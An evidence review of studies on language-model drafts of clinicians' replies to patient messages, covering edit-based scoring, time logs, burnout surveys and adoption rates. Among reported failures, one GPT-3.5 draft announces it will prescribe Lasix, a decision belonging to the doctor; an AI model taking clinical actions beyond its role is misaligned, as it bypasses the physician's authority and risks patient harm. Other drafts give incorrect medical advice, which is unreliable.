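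One patient was furious that a doctor had not refilled an antidepressant and planned to complain to the medical board. The care team opened a refill request the same day. GPT-3.5, given no instructions on how to reply, explained how to file a complaint. When told to answer concisely as the patient's physician, it still encouraged the patient to file one. The answer was polite and acknowledged the frustration, but it did nothing about the missing medicine and could have made the dispute worse.

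The model's answers averaged 119 words, compared with 42 for the care team's, and much of the extra text was general. A patient with pelvic pain asked whether the doctor had screened her for pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctor replied that an examination and three tests at the first visit had all been negative. The model, which had no access to the chart, suggested an appointment for examination and testing. In another case, the model made a decision that belonged to the doctor, writing "I'll proceed with prescribing Lasix for you."

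Baxter and colleagues show why the clinician's reply is an imperfect standard for judging a model's. A man with 23 years of severe pain wrote that it was a miracle he had not killed himself. The clinician disputed his description of himself as terminally ill and urged him to see the glass as half full. The model, answering as his physician, asked him to book an appointment as soon as possible. The researchers noted that readers could take the clinician's tone as dismissive, yet anyone grading the model's reply by its similarity to the clinician's would have marked it down. The study tested GPT-3.5 on its own, which hospitals no longer use. Two researchers compared 50 messages without a scoring guide, so they could identify kinds of failure but not how often they occur.

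### Counting the edits

Automatic scores don't require recruiting judges, and many of them use the clinician's reply as the standard. The simplest is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the reply that the clinician sent. The UW Health team that tested prompts used a version that counts insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of two neighbouring characters. Hu and colleagues report that, by this measure, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts unchanged or nearly so.

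Edit distance is objective and easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how much each change mattered. Changing "you can wait until Monday" to "you can't wait until Monday" adds only two characters but may prevent serious harm. Deleting a 300-character paragraph of pleasantries counts as 300 changes but takes a second or two. Edit distance also leaves out the time the clinician spent reading the draft and checking it against the chart, and it can't be calculated for a draft that nobody opened.

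Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, built a more meaningful version at Dartmouth. They worked with 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 primary care patients and their clinicians from January 2020 to September 2024. Their score, edit-F1, compares a draft with a clinician's reply to the same message:

1. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
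2. For each sentence, a small language model looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds one, the sentence is a match. Otherwise it counts as an expected addition.
3. The software removes the matched passages from the draft and counts the sentences left over as expected deletions.
4. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Edit-F1 combines the two, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

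The small model made the same matching decision as human annotators in 96% of 50 test cases. A second score measures only whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or a backup plan.

The researchers collected three sets of clinicians' replies for comparison. Four paid nurses answered 300 real messages, filling in a form with a box for each theme and imagining they had unlimited time. A primary care doctor answered 100 invented messages in the same way. The third set paired 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent. To protect privacy, the researchers tested the commercial models only on the invented messages. The table gives each model's scores with a plain prompt and then with one that lists the themes.

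| Who wrote the draft | Match with the clinician's sentences | Match on asking about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open model) | 0.05, then 0.09 | 0.42, then 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23, then 0.26 | 0.16, then 0.71 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.25, then 0.22 | 0.49, then 0.87 |
| Another clinician | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The last row compares clinicians with each other. Three clinicians answered 40 of the same messages, and when Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. The best models' drafts therefore match a clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague's would. A low score does not necessarily mean a draft is bad, only that it differs from one person's reply. Clinicians differed most over whether to include a backup plan, which some thought burdened patients more than it helped.

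With a plain prompt, smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers did worse, averaging 0.16 on the invented messages and 0.10 on the nurses' set. Training that rewarded drafts for covering the themes raised these averages to 0.20 and 0.14, and the best small model reached 0.25 on the invented messages. All the models scored poorly when compared with the replies clinicians had actually sent, with a best average of 0.15. Those replies often contained stock paragraphs and facts that were not in the material the models received.

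Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% cut in editing. The arithmetic is correct, but the cut is measured against deleting the entire draft and then typing the entire reply. In practice, a clinician who dislikes a draft starts a blank reply and deletes nothing. Gemini's draft, for example, has a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20. If the doctor's reply has ten sentences, the draft covers about four, and the doctor must write the other six and delete about seventeen unwanted ones. Whether that is quicker than typing ten sentences depends on how long the doctor takes to read and remove the seventeen.

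Edit-F1 can't show whether editing a draft takes physicians longer than writing a reply, because the study didn't time them or send any drafts to patients. Dartmouth's news article says the researchers found that physicians may spend more time editing than writing, but the paper raises this only as a concern and does not test it. The article also says the team analysed 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of these were training data, and the scores come from the three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

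The article also attributes a 33% gain in accuracy and a 26% cut in editing to adapting AI to individual physicians. In the paper, the 33% is a relative gain in edit-F1, consistent with the rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and from 0.16 to 0.20. It came from adapting models to themes that clinicians share, and the researchers conclude that adapting to individuals remains to be done. The 26% cut was the result for Gemini with a longer prompt. Burdick, the family doctor on the team, thought better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but guessed that the benefit would become substantial only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of a draft. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians answered no faster with drafts in the live trials that timed replies.

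### Drafts that draw on more of the chart

Clinicians judge a draft more generously when asked whether they could send it than when asked whether they would have written it. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, gave six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic three drafts for each of 51 messages from early 2026, without telling them which system wrote each draft. One draft came from Epic, and the other two came from systems that Mayo manages itself. In Mayo's systems, one model searches the hospital record and the radiation department's own database, and then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the reply.

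Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the local systems' drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The gaps were widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness. Reviewers complained that some Epic drafts offered reassurance without answering the question, and the completeness of Epic's drafts fell further as messages got harder.

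The most likely explanation is that the local systems had more of the patient's record to work with. But they also had looser prompts and different models, and the department had chosen its models and prompts in a pilot on 24 of its own messages. The researchers could not separate the effects of these differences. They also selected messages that required clinical judgement, so Epic's drafts may compare better on refill requests and paperwork.

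Systems with high scores still gave some incorrect advice. All three recommended a blood test every six months for one man with prostate cancer, which was wrong for his situation. Gemini told another patient to fast before the same test, and one of its drafts mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart. The clinicians also agreed less about correctness than about any other quality. Their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure may be partly due to the ratings being close together, since the clinicians often differed by only a point. Even so, the average rating from six clinicians is a better guide to whether a draft sounds kind than to whether it is correct. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically or measure editing time.

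### A kind, accurate reply that should have been a question

Suppose the draft for the woman with stomach pain has four sentences. It expresses sympathy for her pain, explains that stomach upset is common after a dose increase, suggests smaller meals, and invites her to book a visit if the pain continues. Each sentence is true, and the tone is warm.

Her doctor would have written five sentences: the same sympathy, three questions (how severe the pain is, whether it spreads to her back, and whether she has vomiting or fever), and an instruction to go to an emergency room if the pain is severe. The draft matches only the sympathy, so its edit-F1 is 0.22. A draft that matched only the emergency instruction would also score 0.22 but would be much safer.

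People could easily miss the problem too. A lay reader would probably be satisfied with the draft, because nothing in it shows that a question is missing. A physician who saw only her message might rate the draft highly for accuracy and empathy, but one who found the gallstones in her chart probably would not.

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, had two physicians check 201 drafts written by GPT-3.5 at Ohio State against a standard framework for talking with patients. Rapport was good in 43% of the drafts and poor in 17%, but information gathering was good in 21% and poor in 30%. One draft agreed to a patient's request for a particular blood test when the doctor needed more history first. The physicians said they would use more than half of the drafts, although they found at least one weakness in about 73%, so a draft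 that a physician would use is not necessarily a good reply.

The Dartmouth results suggest that changing the prompt can fix part of this problem. With a plain prompt, the smaller models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts and offered a medical assessment in 89%. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and offered an assessment in 34%. Adding a list of themes that included follow-up questions to the prompt brought all three commercial models' scores for asking questions close to or above a second clinician's.

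It is less clear how often a draft should ask about symptoms. Clinicians included symptom questions in 5% of the replies they sent, the nurses with unlimited time in 23%, and the doctor answering invented messages in 79%. The messages differed between sets, and the form had a box for such questions, which probably prompted people to add them. Busy clinicians may also skip a useful question or phone the patient instead. A model that learns from sent replies will rarely include symptom questions, and one that learns from the forms may include too many. Lee and colleagues found questions that were out of place or redundant, including some that the patient's message had made unnecessary.

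A question is worth asking when different answers would lead to different advice. The woman could wait for an appointment if her pain is mild and comes and goes, but she should go to an emergency room that night if it is severe and spreads to her back. The reply also needs to include advice she can follow until someone reads her answer. Two of the Dartmouth clinicians did this when they answered an invented message about unexplained weakness. One asked seven questions and the other twelve, but both told the patient to arrange an appointment and described the symptoms that need emergency care immediately.

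## Usability for clinicians: felt effort and measured time

A reply draft is usable if a clinician can answer the patient with less effort than they would need without it. That effort includes reading the draft, checking it against the chart and correcting it, so even a well-written draft may be no easier than writing a reply from scratch. Researchers have measured the effort in three ways, and the results often conflict.

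| Measure | Where it comes from | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt effort | A questionnaire about how demanding the work is | Novelty, enthusiasm and who chooses to answer |
| Perceived time saved | The clinician's own estimate | Hopes the clinician had before using the tool |
| Logged time | Time stamps in the EHR's audit log | Interruptions, and work done away from the message |

Studies usually measure felt effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Many hospital studies use a shorter version. Stanford used four items with a combined score from 0 to 100, and measured burnout separately with four questions about work exhaustion, scored from 0 to 4. Some researchers also use the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, with an average of about 68. A clinician can find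 a tool easy to use and still spend longer on each message.

Logged time has two parts: read time, before the click that starts a reply, and write time, after it.

### Stanford's pilot in 2023

Stanford collected all three measures in July and August 2023. Garcia and colleagues followed 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology for five weeks after GPT-4 drafts appeared in their in-baskets and compared their logged times with their times from an earlier five-week period.

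Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 and the exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62. Replies were no faster, averaging 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it. Reading and writing times both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance.

Clinicians' time per reply rose by an average of 11.8 seconds, but clinicians varied so widely that the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 seconds shorter and 29 seconds longer. That range rules out a large saving across the inbox, but not a saving on the replies that began as drafts, because there were so few of them. The average clinician sent about 79 replies during the pilot and started about nine of them from a draft. If each of those nine had been half a minute quicker, the average over all 79 would have fallen by only three seconds.

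Nine drafts in five weeks is fewer than two a week, which seems too few to lower anyone's task-load score by 14 points. Survey respondents may have used more drafts than average, or they may have felt relieved to know that help was available. But the pilot had no control group, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and the awareness of being studied may have improved the scores.

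Clinicians' perceptions of time saved are even less reliable. Before the pilot, clinicians tended to agree that drafts would save them time, averaging 2.23 on a scale where 1 is the strongest agreement. After five weeks of experience the average was almost unchanged at 2.29, so their later answers may mostly reflect their earlier expectations.

Among clinical pharmacists in primary care, felt effort fell while measured time rose. They used drafts more than any other group. Their task load fell from 60 to 38, and they agreed even more strongly after the pilot that drafts saved time, but their logged time per reply rose by an average of 54 seconds. There were only eight of them, so the rise may be chance, but the logs don't show the time saving they reported.

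### Longer reading in San Diego and Groningen

UC San Diego's trial, also in the summer of 2023, had a comparison group, unlike Stanford's. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later. They also tracked 70 physicians who had not volunteered and never got drafts. The trial covered nine weeks and about 10,700 replies.

Access to drafts increased read time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Write time fell by 5.9%, but the plausible range ran from a 16.6% cut to a 6.2% rise. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20% cut, which is outside that range.

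These changes are small in absolute terms. The median read time in the first group rose from 26 seconds to 31. In the delayed group it rose from 25 to 29 during the three weeks before any drafts arrived, so part of the first group's increase may have been unrelated to the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that read time rose because physicians had two texts to read and may also have been looking for hallucinations.

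*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a university hospital in Groningen between March and June 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts in Dutch. The table shows where the time went, in median seconds. Each column has its own median, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.

| How the physician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
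|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started from the draft and kept less than a tenth of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

When physicians kept a draft, they spent about 14 seconds less writing but about 19 seconds more beforehand. Opening a draft and then deleting most of it took longer than starting from scratch, and physicians did this in 302 of the 529 replies that began as drafts. The weighted average for replies that began as drafts was about 163 seconds, six seconds longer than for replies started from scratch.

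Among the drafts that physicians kept, the delay before writing was about the same for short ones (56 seconds) and long ones (55 seconds), although the long drafts had about three times as many words. Physicians therefore probably spend the extra time deciding whether the draft fits the patient, a decision that better writing would not speed up much. Short drafts may still offer the best chance of saving time, since replies based on them took only 117 seconds in total, though some of that advantage must come from simpler questions.

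Physicians who kept a draft sent longer replies, at 54 words compared with 34 for replies started from scratch, in the same amount of time. The added length is a benefit only if patients wanted it.

### Which staff save time

A longer pilot did find a time saving. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (Proctor, Lawton and Sinha, 2025) followed 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties from August 2023 to July 2024. Participants used GPT-4 drafts 38% of the time, and using one shortened response time by an average of 13 seconds (23 for support staff and 3 for clinicians).

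Clinicians choose which drafts to use, probably more often for easy messages, so the drafts themselves may save less than 13 seconds. The same caution applies at NYU, where the median time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, time spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving.

The gap between support staff and clinicians probably comes from the kind of message each group answers. A scheduler can check a draft about an appointment against the calendar, but a doctor has to check a draft about a symptom against the patient's history. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that fits this explanation. Physicians spent the most time per message on clinical interpretation, but scheduling edits took the most time in total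 because they were so frequent. The scheduling edits look easier to prevent, since a model with the clinic's calendar and booking rules should get more of those details right.

These figures don't measure turnaround time, which is how long the patient waits for an answer. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a retrospective study in which turnaround time rose with the adoption of a drafting tool, although the drafts were linked to faster replies. After-hours work did not fall. One possible explanation for such results, from *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), is that drafts can slow a hospital network's communication unless clinicians actively engage with them.

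### From seconds per reply to minutes per day

Suppose a clinician answers 20 patient messages a day, the upper end of what Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite, and each study's average change applies to every reply. With the UC San Diego averages, a 26-second read time would rise by 21.8% and a 70-second write time would fall by 5.9%, a net increase of about 1.5 seconds per reply, or about 31 seconds a day.

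| Study | Change per reply | Change over 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Proctor and colleagues, clinicians | 3 seconds shorter | 1 minute saved |
| Proctor and colleagues, support staff | 23 seconds shorter | About 8 minutes saved |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, drafts that physicians kept | 4 seconds shorter | Just over 1 minute saved |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | About 1.5 seconds longer | Half a minute lost |
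| Garcia and colleagues | 11.8 seconds longer | About 4 minutes lost |

The first three rows overstate the time saved because they assume that the person uses a draft every time. Clinicians in Proctor and colleagues' pilot used drafts 43% of the time, which reduces their saving to about 26 seconds a day. The Stanford estimate is uncertain, ranging from about two minutes saved to ten minutes lost.

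Small savings per message add up for support staff who answer many messages. Someone who answers 100 messages a day, uses a draft for a third of them and saves 23 seconds each time would save about 13 minutes a day. A hospital that wants to save time would do better to start with staff who answer many routine messages than with its doctors.

Drafted replies can be compared with AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. In a study of 8,581 clinicians cited by *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopting a scribe was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR per eight scheduled hours. To match that over 20 replies, drafts would have to save about 40 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's Tim Burdick hoped better drafts might save an hour a day. Twenty replies at Stanford's average take about 87 minutes, so drafts would have to cut that time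 by more than two-thirds to save an hour.

All four studies in the table tested GPT-4. Cao and colleagues found that drafts from newer systems with access to more of the chart needed much less editing, but they leave open whether this makes clinicians faster. Less editing would shorten the writing, but the clinician would still have to decide whether the draft was right.

### What the logs miss

Clinicians who like the drafts can fairly object that audit logs measure the wrong thing, because the logs don't distinguish a doctor who is thinking about a reply from one who has taken a phone call. Garcia and colleagues dropped only intervals longer than 50 minutes, while Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues dropped reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six. Under the 50-minute cutoff, one 40-minute interruption per hundred messages would raise the average by 24 seconds, more than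 any change in the table.

But interruptions were presumably about as common before the drafts arrived as afterwards. They make a small saving hard to detect, but they would not hide a large one. Tai-Seale and colleagues also analysed the logarithms of their times, which reduces the influence of a few very long intervals, and again found no clear saving.

The logs also leave out some of the work. Because the clock starts when the clinician last opened the message, if a doctor reads it, checks the chart and comes back, the logs probably omit the time before the return. Small and colleagues cite estimates that each additional message adds more than two minutes of EHR time, including searching for information, placing orders and documenting. A draft helps little with most of this. If it prompted a doctor to look up more or less than usual, the read and write times might not show the difference.

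Measured time does not capture mental effort. Guo and colleagues list frequent shifts of attention and a heavier cognitive load among the burdens of inbox work, and two replies that each take 150 seconds can require very different amounts of effort. This is a good reason to measure felt effort alongside time, preferably with a control group, but a lower task load score does not show that clinicians saved time.

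### Drafted comments on test results

Stanford's tool for drafting comments on test results got even better survey ratings. In early 2025, Shah and colleagues surveyed clinicians who had used the tool, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for four or eight weeks. Of the 93 who answered, 85% found it easy to use, 71% said it made them more efficient, and 83% expected to keep using it long term. Their median estimate was that it saved 1.1 minutes per result, though individual estimates ranged from five minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

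Over ten results a day, 1.1 minutes each would come to 11 minutes, close to the figure for scribes. But Shah and colleagues did not log times, and the 93 respondents were only 38% of the clinicians who had used the tool at least once. Those who tried it and gave up were probably less likely to answer. In 2023, Stanford's clinicians also believed that reply drafts saved time, but the logs showed no saving.

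AI drafts may save more time on result comments. A scan report already contains most of what the comment has to explain, so the clinician may have less to look up. One respondent also found the imaging comments the closest to their own wording. The saving also depends on what the clinician did before. One who already used a stored phrase for laboratory comments found the AI slower. Another, who used to skip some results, now commented on all of them, which takes more time.

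About 42% of respondents felt motivated to send comments more often. This may be good for patients, but it would use up some of the time saved. One clinician cut back on using the drafts because patients wrote back with more questions.

### Do drafts reduce burnout?

The usual case for reply drafts is that they save time and therefore reduce burnout. The argument needs five premises:

1. Writing to patients takes up a large part of clinicians' inbox time.
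2. Starting from a draft makes the writing quicker.
3. Reading and checking the draft does not use up the time saved.
4. Clinicians keep the remaining time instead of spending it on longer replies or more messages.
5. Less time in the inbox means less burnout.

Writing replies to patients is only part of clinicians' inbox work. At Stanford, writing took a little over half of the logged time per reply. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites about 150 inbox messages a day for a typical primary care physician, which take an hour and a half. If about 20 of them come from patients, a tool that drafts replies to patients doesn't help with most of the inbox.

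The second premise holds when the clinician keeps the draft, which saved 14 seconds in Groningen. The third premise fails for physicians, because extra time before writing cancelled that saving in Groningen and reading took longer in San Diego. It may hold for support staff with routine messages. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because replies got longer in both places.

The fifth premise is plausible, but it rests mostly on associations, and time is only one of the things clinicians complain about. In *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians*, one doctor called the in-basket "the bane of a primary care doctor's experience". Participants also described automatic notifications they didn't need, and messages that reached them because medical assistants weren't trained to handle them. Better filtering and triage would help with both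 problems, which reply drafts don't address.

The conclusion could still be true for a different reason. Exhaustion scores at Stanford fell while reply times did not, so if the drafts caused the fall, they did so without saving time. Starting from a draft may be less tiring. A clinician with an empty box has to find a first sentence, choose a tone and put medical reasoning into plain words, perhaps 20 times a day and between other tasks. One Stanford clinician had not noticed the work of putting reasoning into plain words until the drafts helped with it. A physician at UC San Diego liked getting more empathy into replies without typing it all out.

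Results from scribes give this explanation some support. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, Wang and Wang (2026) review 17 studies of generative AI in hospital workflows. They describe a small randomised trial among paediatric specialists in which a scribe improved clinicians' experience and burnout but did not significantly change the time they spent on notes or on evening work. Across the 17 studies, felt workload, logged efficiency and adoption did not consistently improve together.

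There is much less evidence on effort for reply drafts. UC San Diego's randomised trial reported time, length and willingness to recommend the tool, but not task load. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) searched the literature to January 2026 and found 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with validated questionnaires. The only one about an inbox tool was Stanford's uncontrolled pilot. A trial that randomised clinicians and surveyed both groups could settle the matter fairly easily, because the logs and questionnaires already exist.

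Such a trial could also find that effort goes up. In one study that Gong and colleagues include, an AI alert for sepsis raised the workload score from 43 to 57 in a children's emergency department. They call the work of checking AI output "verification burden", and none of their 21 studies measured it with a validated instrument. A draft can also feel easy because the clinician isn't checking it closely. The longer read times at UC San Diego suggest that physicians there checked the drafts in the first weeks, though one worried about missing inaccuracies on a busy day.

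## Adoption by clinicians: who uses the drafts and why most are passed over

In several live studies, clinicians ignored at least four out of five drafts. How bad that looks depends on what the researchers counted. Adoption is the share of all potential users who take up a tool and keep using it, but many published figures measure something narrower.

### What counts as adoption

A hospital may license the drafting feature and never switch it on, or switch it on and have no clinicians use it. The EHR shows the draft next to the patient's message, so a clinician can open a draft without reading it. Clinicians who start from a draft may still delete all of it, and those who use drafts every day in the first month may have stopped by the sixth.

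Epic says that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but those customers are organisations, and the figure doesn't show how many of their clinicians have used a draft. In a study of Columbia University Irving Medical Center, "adoption" meant that the hospital had switched on Epic's drafts in December 2024. The study covered 983,154 first responses from 1,542 clinicians, and Yesil reports that patients waited 8.6% longer for an answer after the rollout. The wait was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft, so either figure could be presented as the effect of adoption.

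Neither cleanly measures the effect of drafts, because clinicians choose which drafts to use and other changes at the hospital could have slowed replies in the same months. Using a draft was also associated with more after-hours replies to messages that arrived after hours (up 4.52 percentage points) and fewer after-hours replies to daytime questions about test results (down 3.67 points), although these results depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

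The usual measure of adoption is the utilisation rate, the share of eligible messages for which the clinician started from the draft. Wang and Wang recommend that hospitals define eligibility before launch and separately record the messages the software could not handle, the hours it was down, and the times a clinician chose not to use it. They distinguish adoption from penetration (whether use reaches all the departments, roles and shifts it could) and sustainability (whether use lasts after the early support ends). Of the 17 studies they reviewed, 14 reported on adoption or readiness for it, five reported on penetration, and only one gave even a limited sign of continued use.

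### One clinic, three figures

Suppose a clinic has 20 doctors and nurses, and in one month the software drafts replies to 1,000 messages, 50 for each clinician. The clinic could truthfully report any of these figures.

| What the clinic counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who started from a draft at least once | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Drafts that staff started from | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
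| Drafts that staff sent almost unchanged | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

The adoption rate depends on which drafts, staff and messages the clinic counts. The 30 drafts sent almost unchanged are 15% of the 200 that staff used. If three enthusiasts account for 120 of the 200, the other 17 people used only about 9% of the drafts they received. Some of the 1,000 messages probably just say thank you and need no reply, and leaving them out would raise the rate even if staff used no more drafts.

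The same effect appears in a survey of clinicians using Stanford's tool for drafting comments on test results. Shah and colleagues found that 54 of the 93 respondents (58%) reported using it frequently, but those 54 are 22% of the 244 clinicians who had tried it. The true share of frequent users is at least 22%, and higher if any clinicians who skipped the survey also used it often.

### NYU: a fifth of the drafts

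A study at NYU Langone ran from October 2023 to August 2024 and covered more than 55,000 patient messages. Clinicians and support staff could start with the draft, begin a reply from scratch or use their usual reply screen. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, they started with the draft 19.4% of the time when the software showed one. The rate rose modestly during the study as the hospital improved its prompts.

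Staff were more likely to use drafts that were shorter, easier to read, more informative, and slightly warmer and more human in tone. Physicians leaned towards concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to friendliness. These are correlations, so they don't prove that shortening a draft would make a physician use it. Short drafts often answer simple questions, for which any draft may be good enough.

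The median reply was 24 seconds, or 7%, quicker with a draft. Since staff used fewer than a fifth of the drafts, the average saving was only about 4.7 seconds per message that had one. If checking a draft takes longer than that, the tool slows staff down overall. At 240 words a minute, five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, perhaps the greeting and the first sentence. This calculation is rough because it treats the gap between two medians as an average saving and assumes that people who wrote from scratch had glanced at the draft first.

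Discarded drafts are a burden even when each one takes little effort to dismiss. The NYU researchers argue that writing text for every message creates clutter, and that reviewing a constant stream of it takes mental effort. Clinicians can avoid that effort by learning to ignore the drafts, but then they miss the good ones too.

### Wisconsin: fewer complaints, less use

At UW Health, 27 physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry used 1,327 (17.5%) of 7,605 GPT-4 drafts between the end of April and mid-December 2023. They sent 202 drafts with little or no editing, which is 15% of the drafts they used and 2.6% of all drafts, the figure that reviews often quote. By the hospital's edit-distance score, about half of the used drafts were at least two-thirds similar to the message the physician sent.

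Afshar and colleagues expected their revised prompt, introduced on 30 August, to increase use of the drafts. Physicians started from 778 of 3,882 drafts (20.0%) before the change and 549 of 3,723 (14.7%) after it. The difference was not significant in a simple comparison, but use fell in an analysis that allowed for differences between physicians. Meanwhile, the share of drafts that got a thumbs-down dropped from 12.0% to 8.2%.

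The researchers read the drop in thumbs-downs as a sign of better drafts, and suggest that physicians had formed an opinion of the tool early and did not revise it. That is plausible, but physicians may instead have been paying less attention to the drafts. Thumbs-downs fell by about a third and use fell by about a quarter, which is roughly what one would expect if physicians had stopped reading many of the drafts and so didn't rate them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

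In December 2023 the hospital added 17 nurses and gave more training. Over the next two months the group used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8%. Because the nurses and the training were added together, it's hard to tell which caused the increase. If the physicians had kept using 15% of their drafts and had received half of all drafts, the nurses would have had to use about 57% of theirs to reach the overall rate.

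### Colorado: the nurses liked it most

Use was lower still at UCHealth in Colorado, where nine clinics tried GPT-4 drafts between September 2023 and March 2024. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) report in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* that staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%).

Two weeks after the last clinic started using the tool, 69 people answered a survey. Eleven of the 12 nurses agreed that they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians and seven of the 14 medical assistants. The hospital also calculated a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it, and can range from −100 to 100. The score was 58 among nurses, −29 among medical assistants and −43 among physicians and advanced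 practice clinicians.

English and colleagues think the groups see different messages. Physicians may get the complex ones, which are harder for the model, and medical assistants may regard anything clinical as outside their job. Nurses benefited partly from being able to finish messages themselves, and nine of the 12 said they could deal with more without forwarding them. When a draft lets a nurse answer a message without forwarding it, the doctor doesn't have to open it, but the doctor's own utilisation rate would not reflect that.

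This evidence is still thin. There were only twelve nurses, the survey recorded opinions rather than actual use, and the 12% figure combines all roles. English and colleagues note that earlier reports found primary care nurses unhappy with such tools. Support staff also do not always use drafts more than clinicians do. In the yearlong pilot in 13 specialties, where use averaged 38%, clinicians started from drafts more often than schedulers did.

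### Groningen: 58% or 25%

The Dutch study has the highest headline figure for draft use of the four. Physicians in Groningen started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies but kept at least a tenth of its text in only 227 (25%). Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some physicians clicked on the draft by accident when they wanted a blank reply.

The table shows seven of the 14 specialties. Both percentages are shares of all the replies that the specialty sent.

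| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Kept at least a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 60% |
| Orthopaedics | 27 | 100% | 41% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 95 | 93% | 40% |
| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 19% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 16% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 15% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 11% |

Every specialty had the same prompts, so the differences in draft use between specialties must come from the messages, the physicians or their routines. The researchers suggest that drafts may work better for questions about procedures, but they did not ask physicians why they did or didn't use them. The average physician in the study sent only about nine replies in 16 weeks, so one or two physicians who used drafts often could easily account for a result like the one in orthopaedics.

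Even the 25% is not directly comparable with NYU's or Wisconsin's figure. Physicians in Groningen had to complete an online course before getting access, which probably put off the least interested. Groningen also measured use as a share of replies sent, whereas Wisconsin and Colorado used drafts generated. If a doctor telephones the patient instead of replying, the draft counts as unused in Colorado but is left out of the Groningen figure. However, to comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, which may have lowered its figure by making the drafts less useful for answering medical questions.

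### Why clinicians pass drafts over

In the examples, missing context is the most common reason clinicians pass over drafts. One Colorado patient wrote that a thin, yellowish liquid had streamed from one nostril. The draft suggested a possible leak of the fluid around the brain and urged an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues commented that this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not clinically relevant in the clinic that received it. The software had not given the model the type of clinic.

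The model did much better when it had the right note. Another patient asked what to do about "knuckle swallow in the morning". The draft correctly read this as swelling and linked it to the rheumatoid arthritis mentioned in the last clinic note. One staff member said the answers were sometimes "astoundingly helpful" and sometimes no help at all. This gives clinicians a reason to skip the drafts, because they can't tell whether one is helpful without reading it.

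At Ohio State, Lee and colleagues found weaknesses in how the draft gave information in 33 of 62 replies to clerical messages (53%), compared with 56 of 139 replies to general ones (40%). The answer to a clerical question, such as whether a form has gone out, is often recorded somewhere the model can't access.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) lists mismatch with clinicians' writing style among the major barriers to use. Patients know the voice of a doctor who has written to them for ten years, and rewriting a draft in that voice can be more work than typing two sentences. NYU found that physicians and support staff want different amounts of warmth, which makes the mismatch harder to fix with one prompt for everyone.

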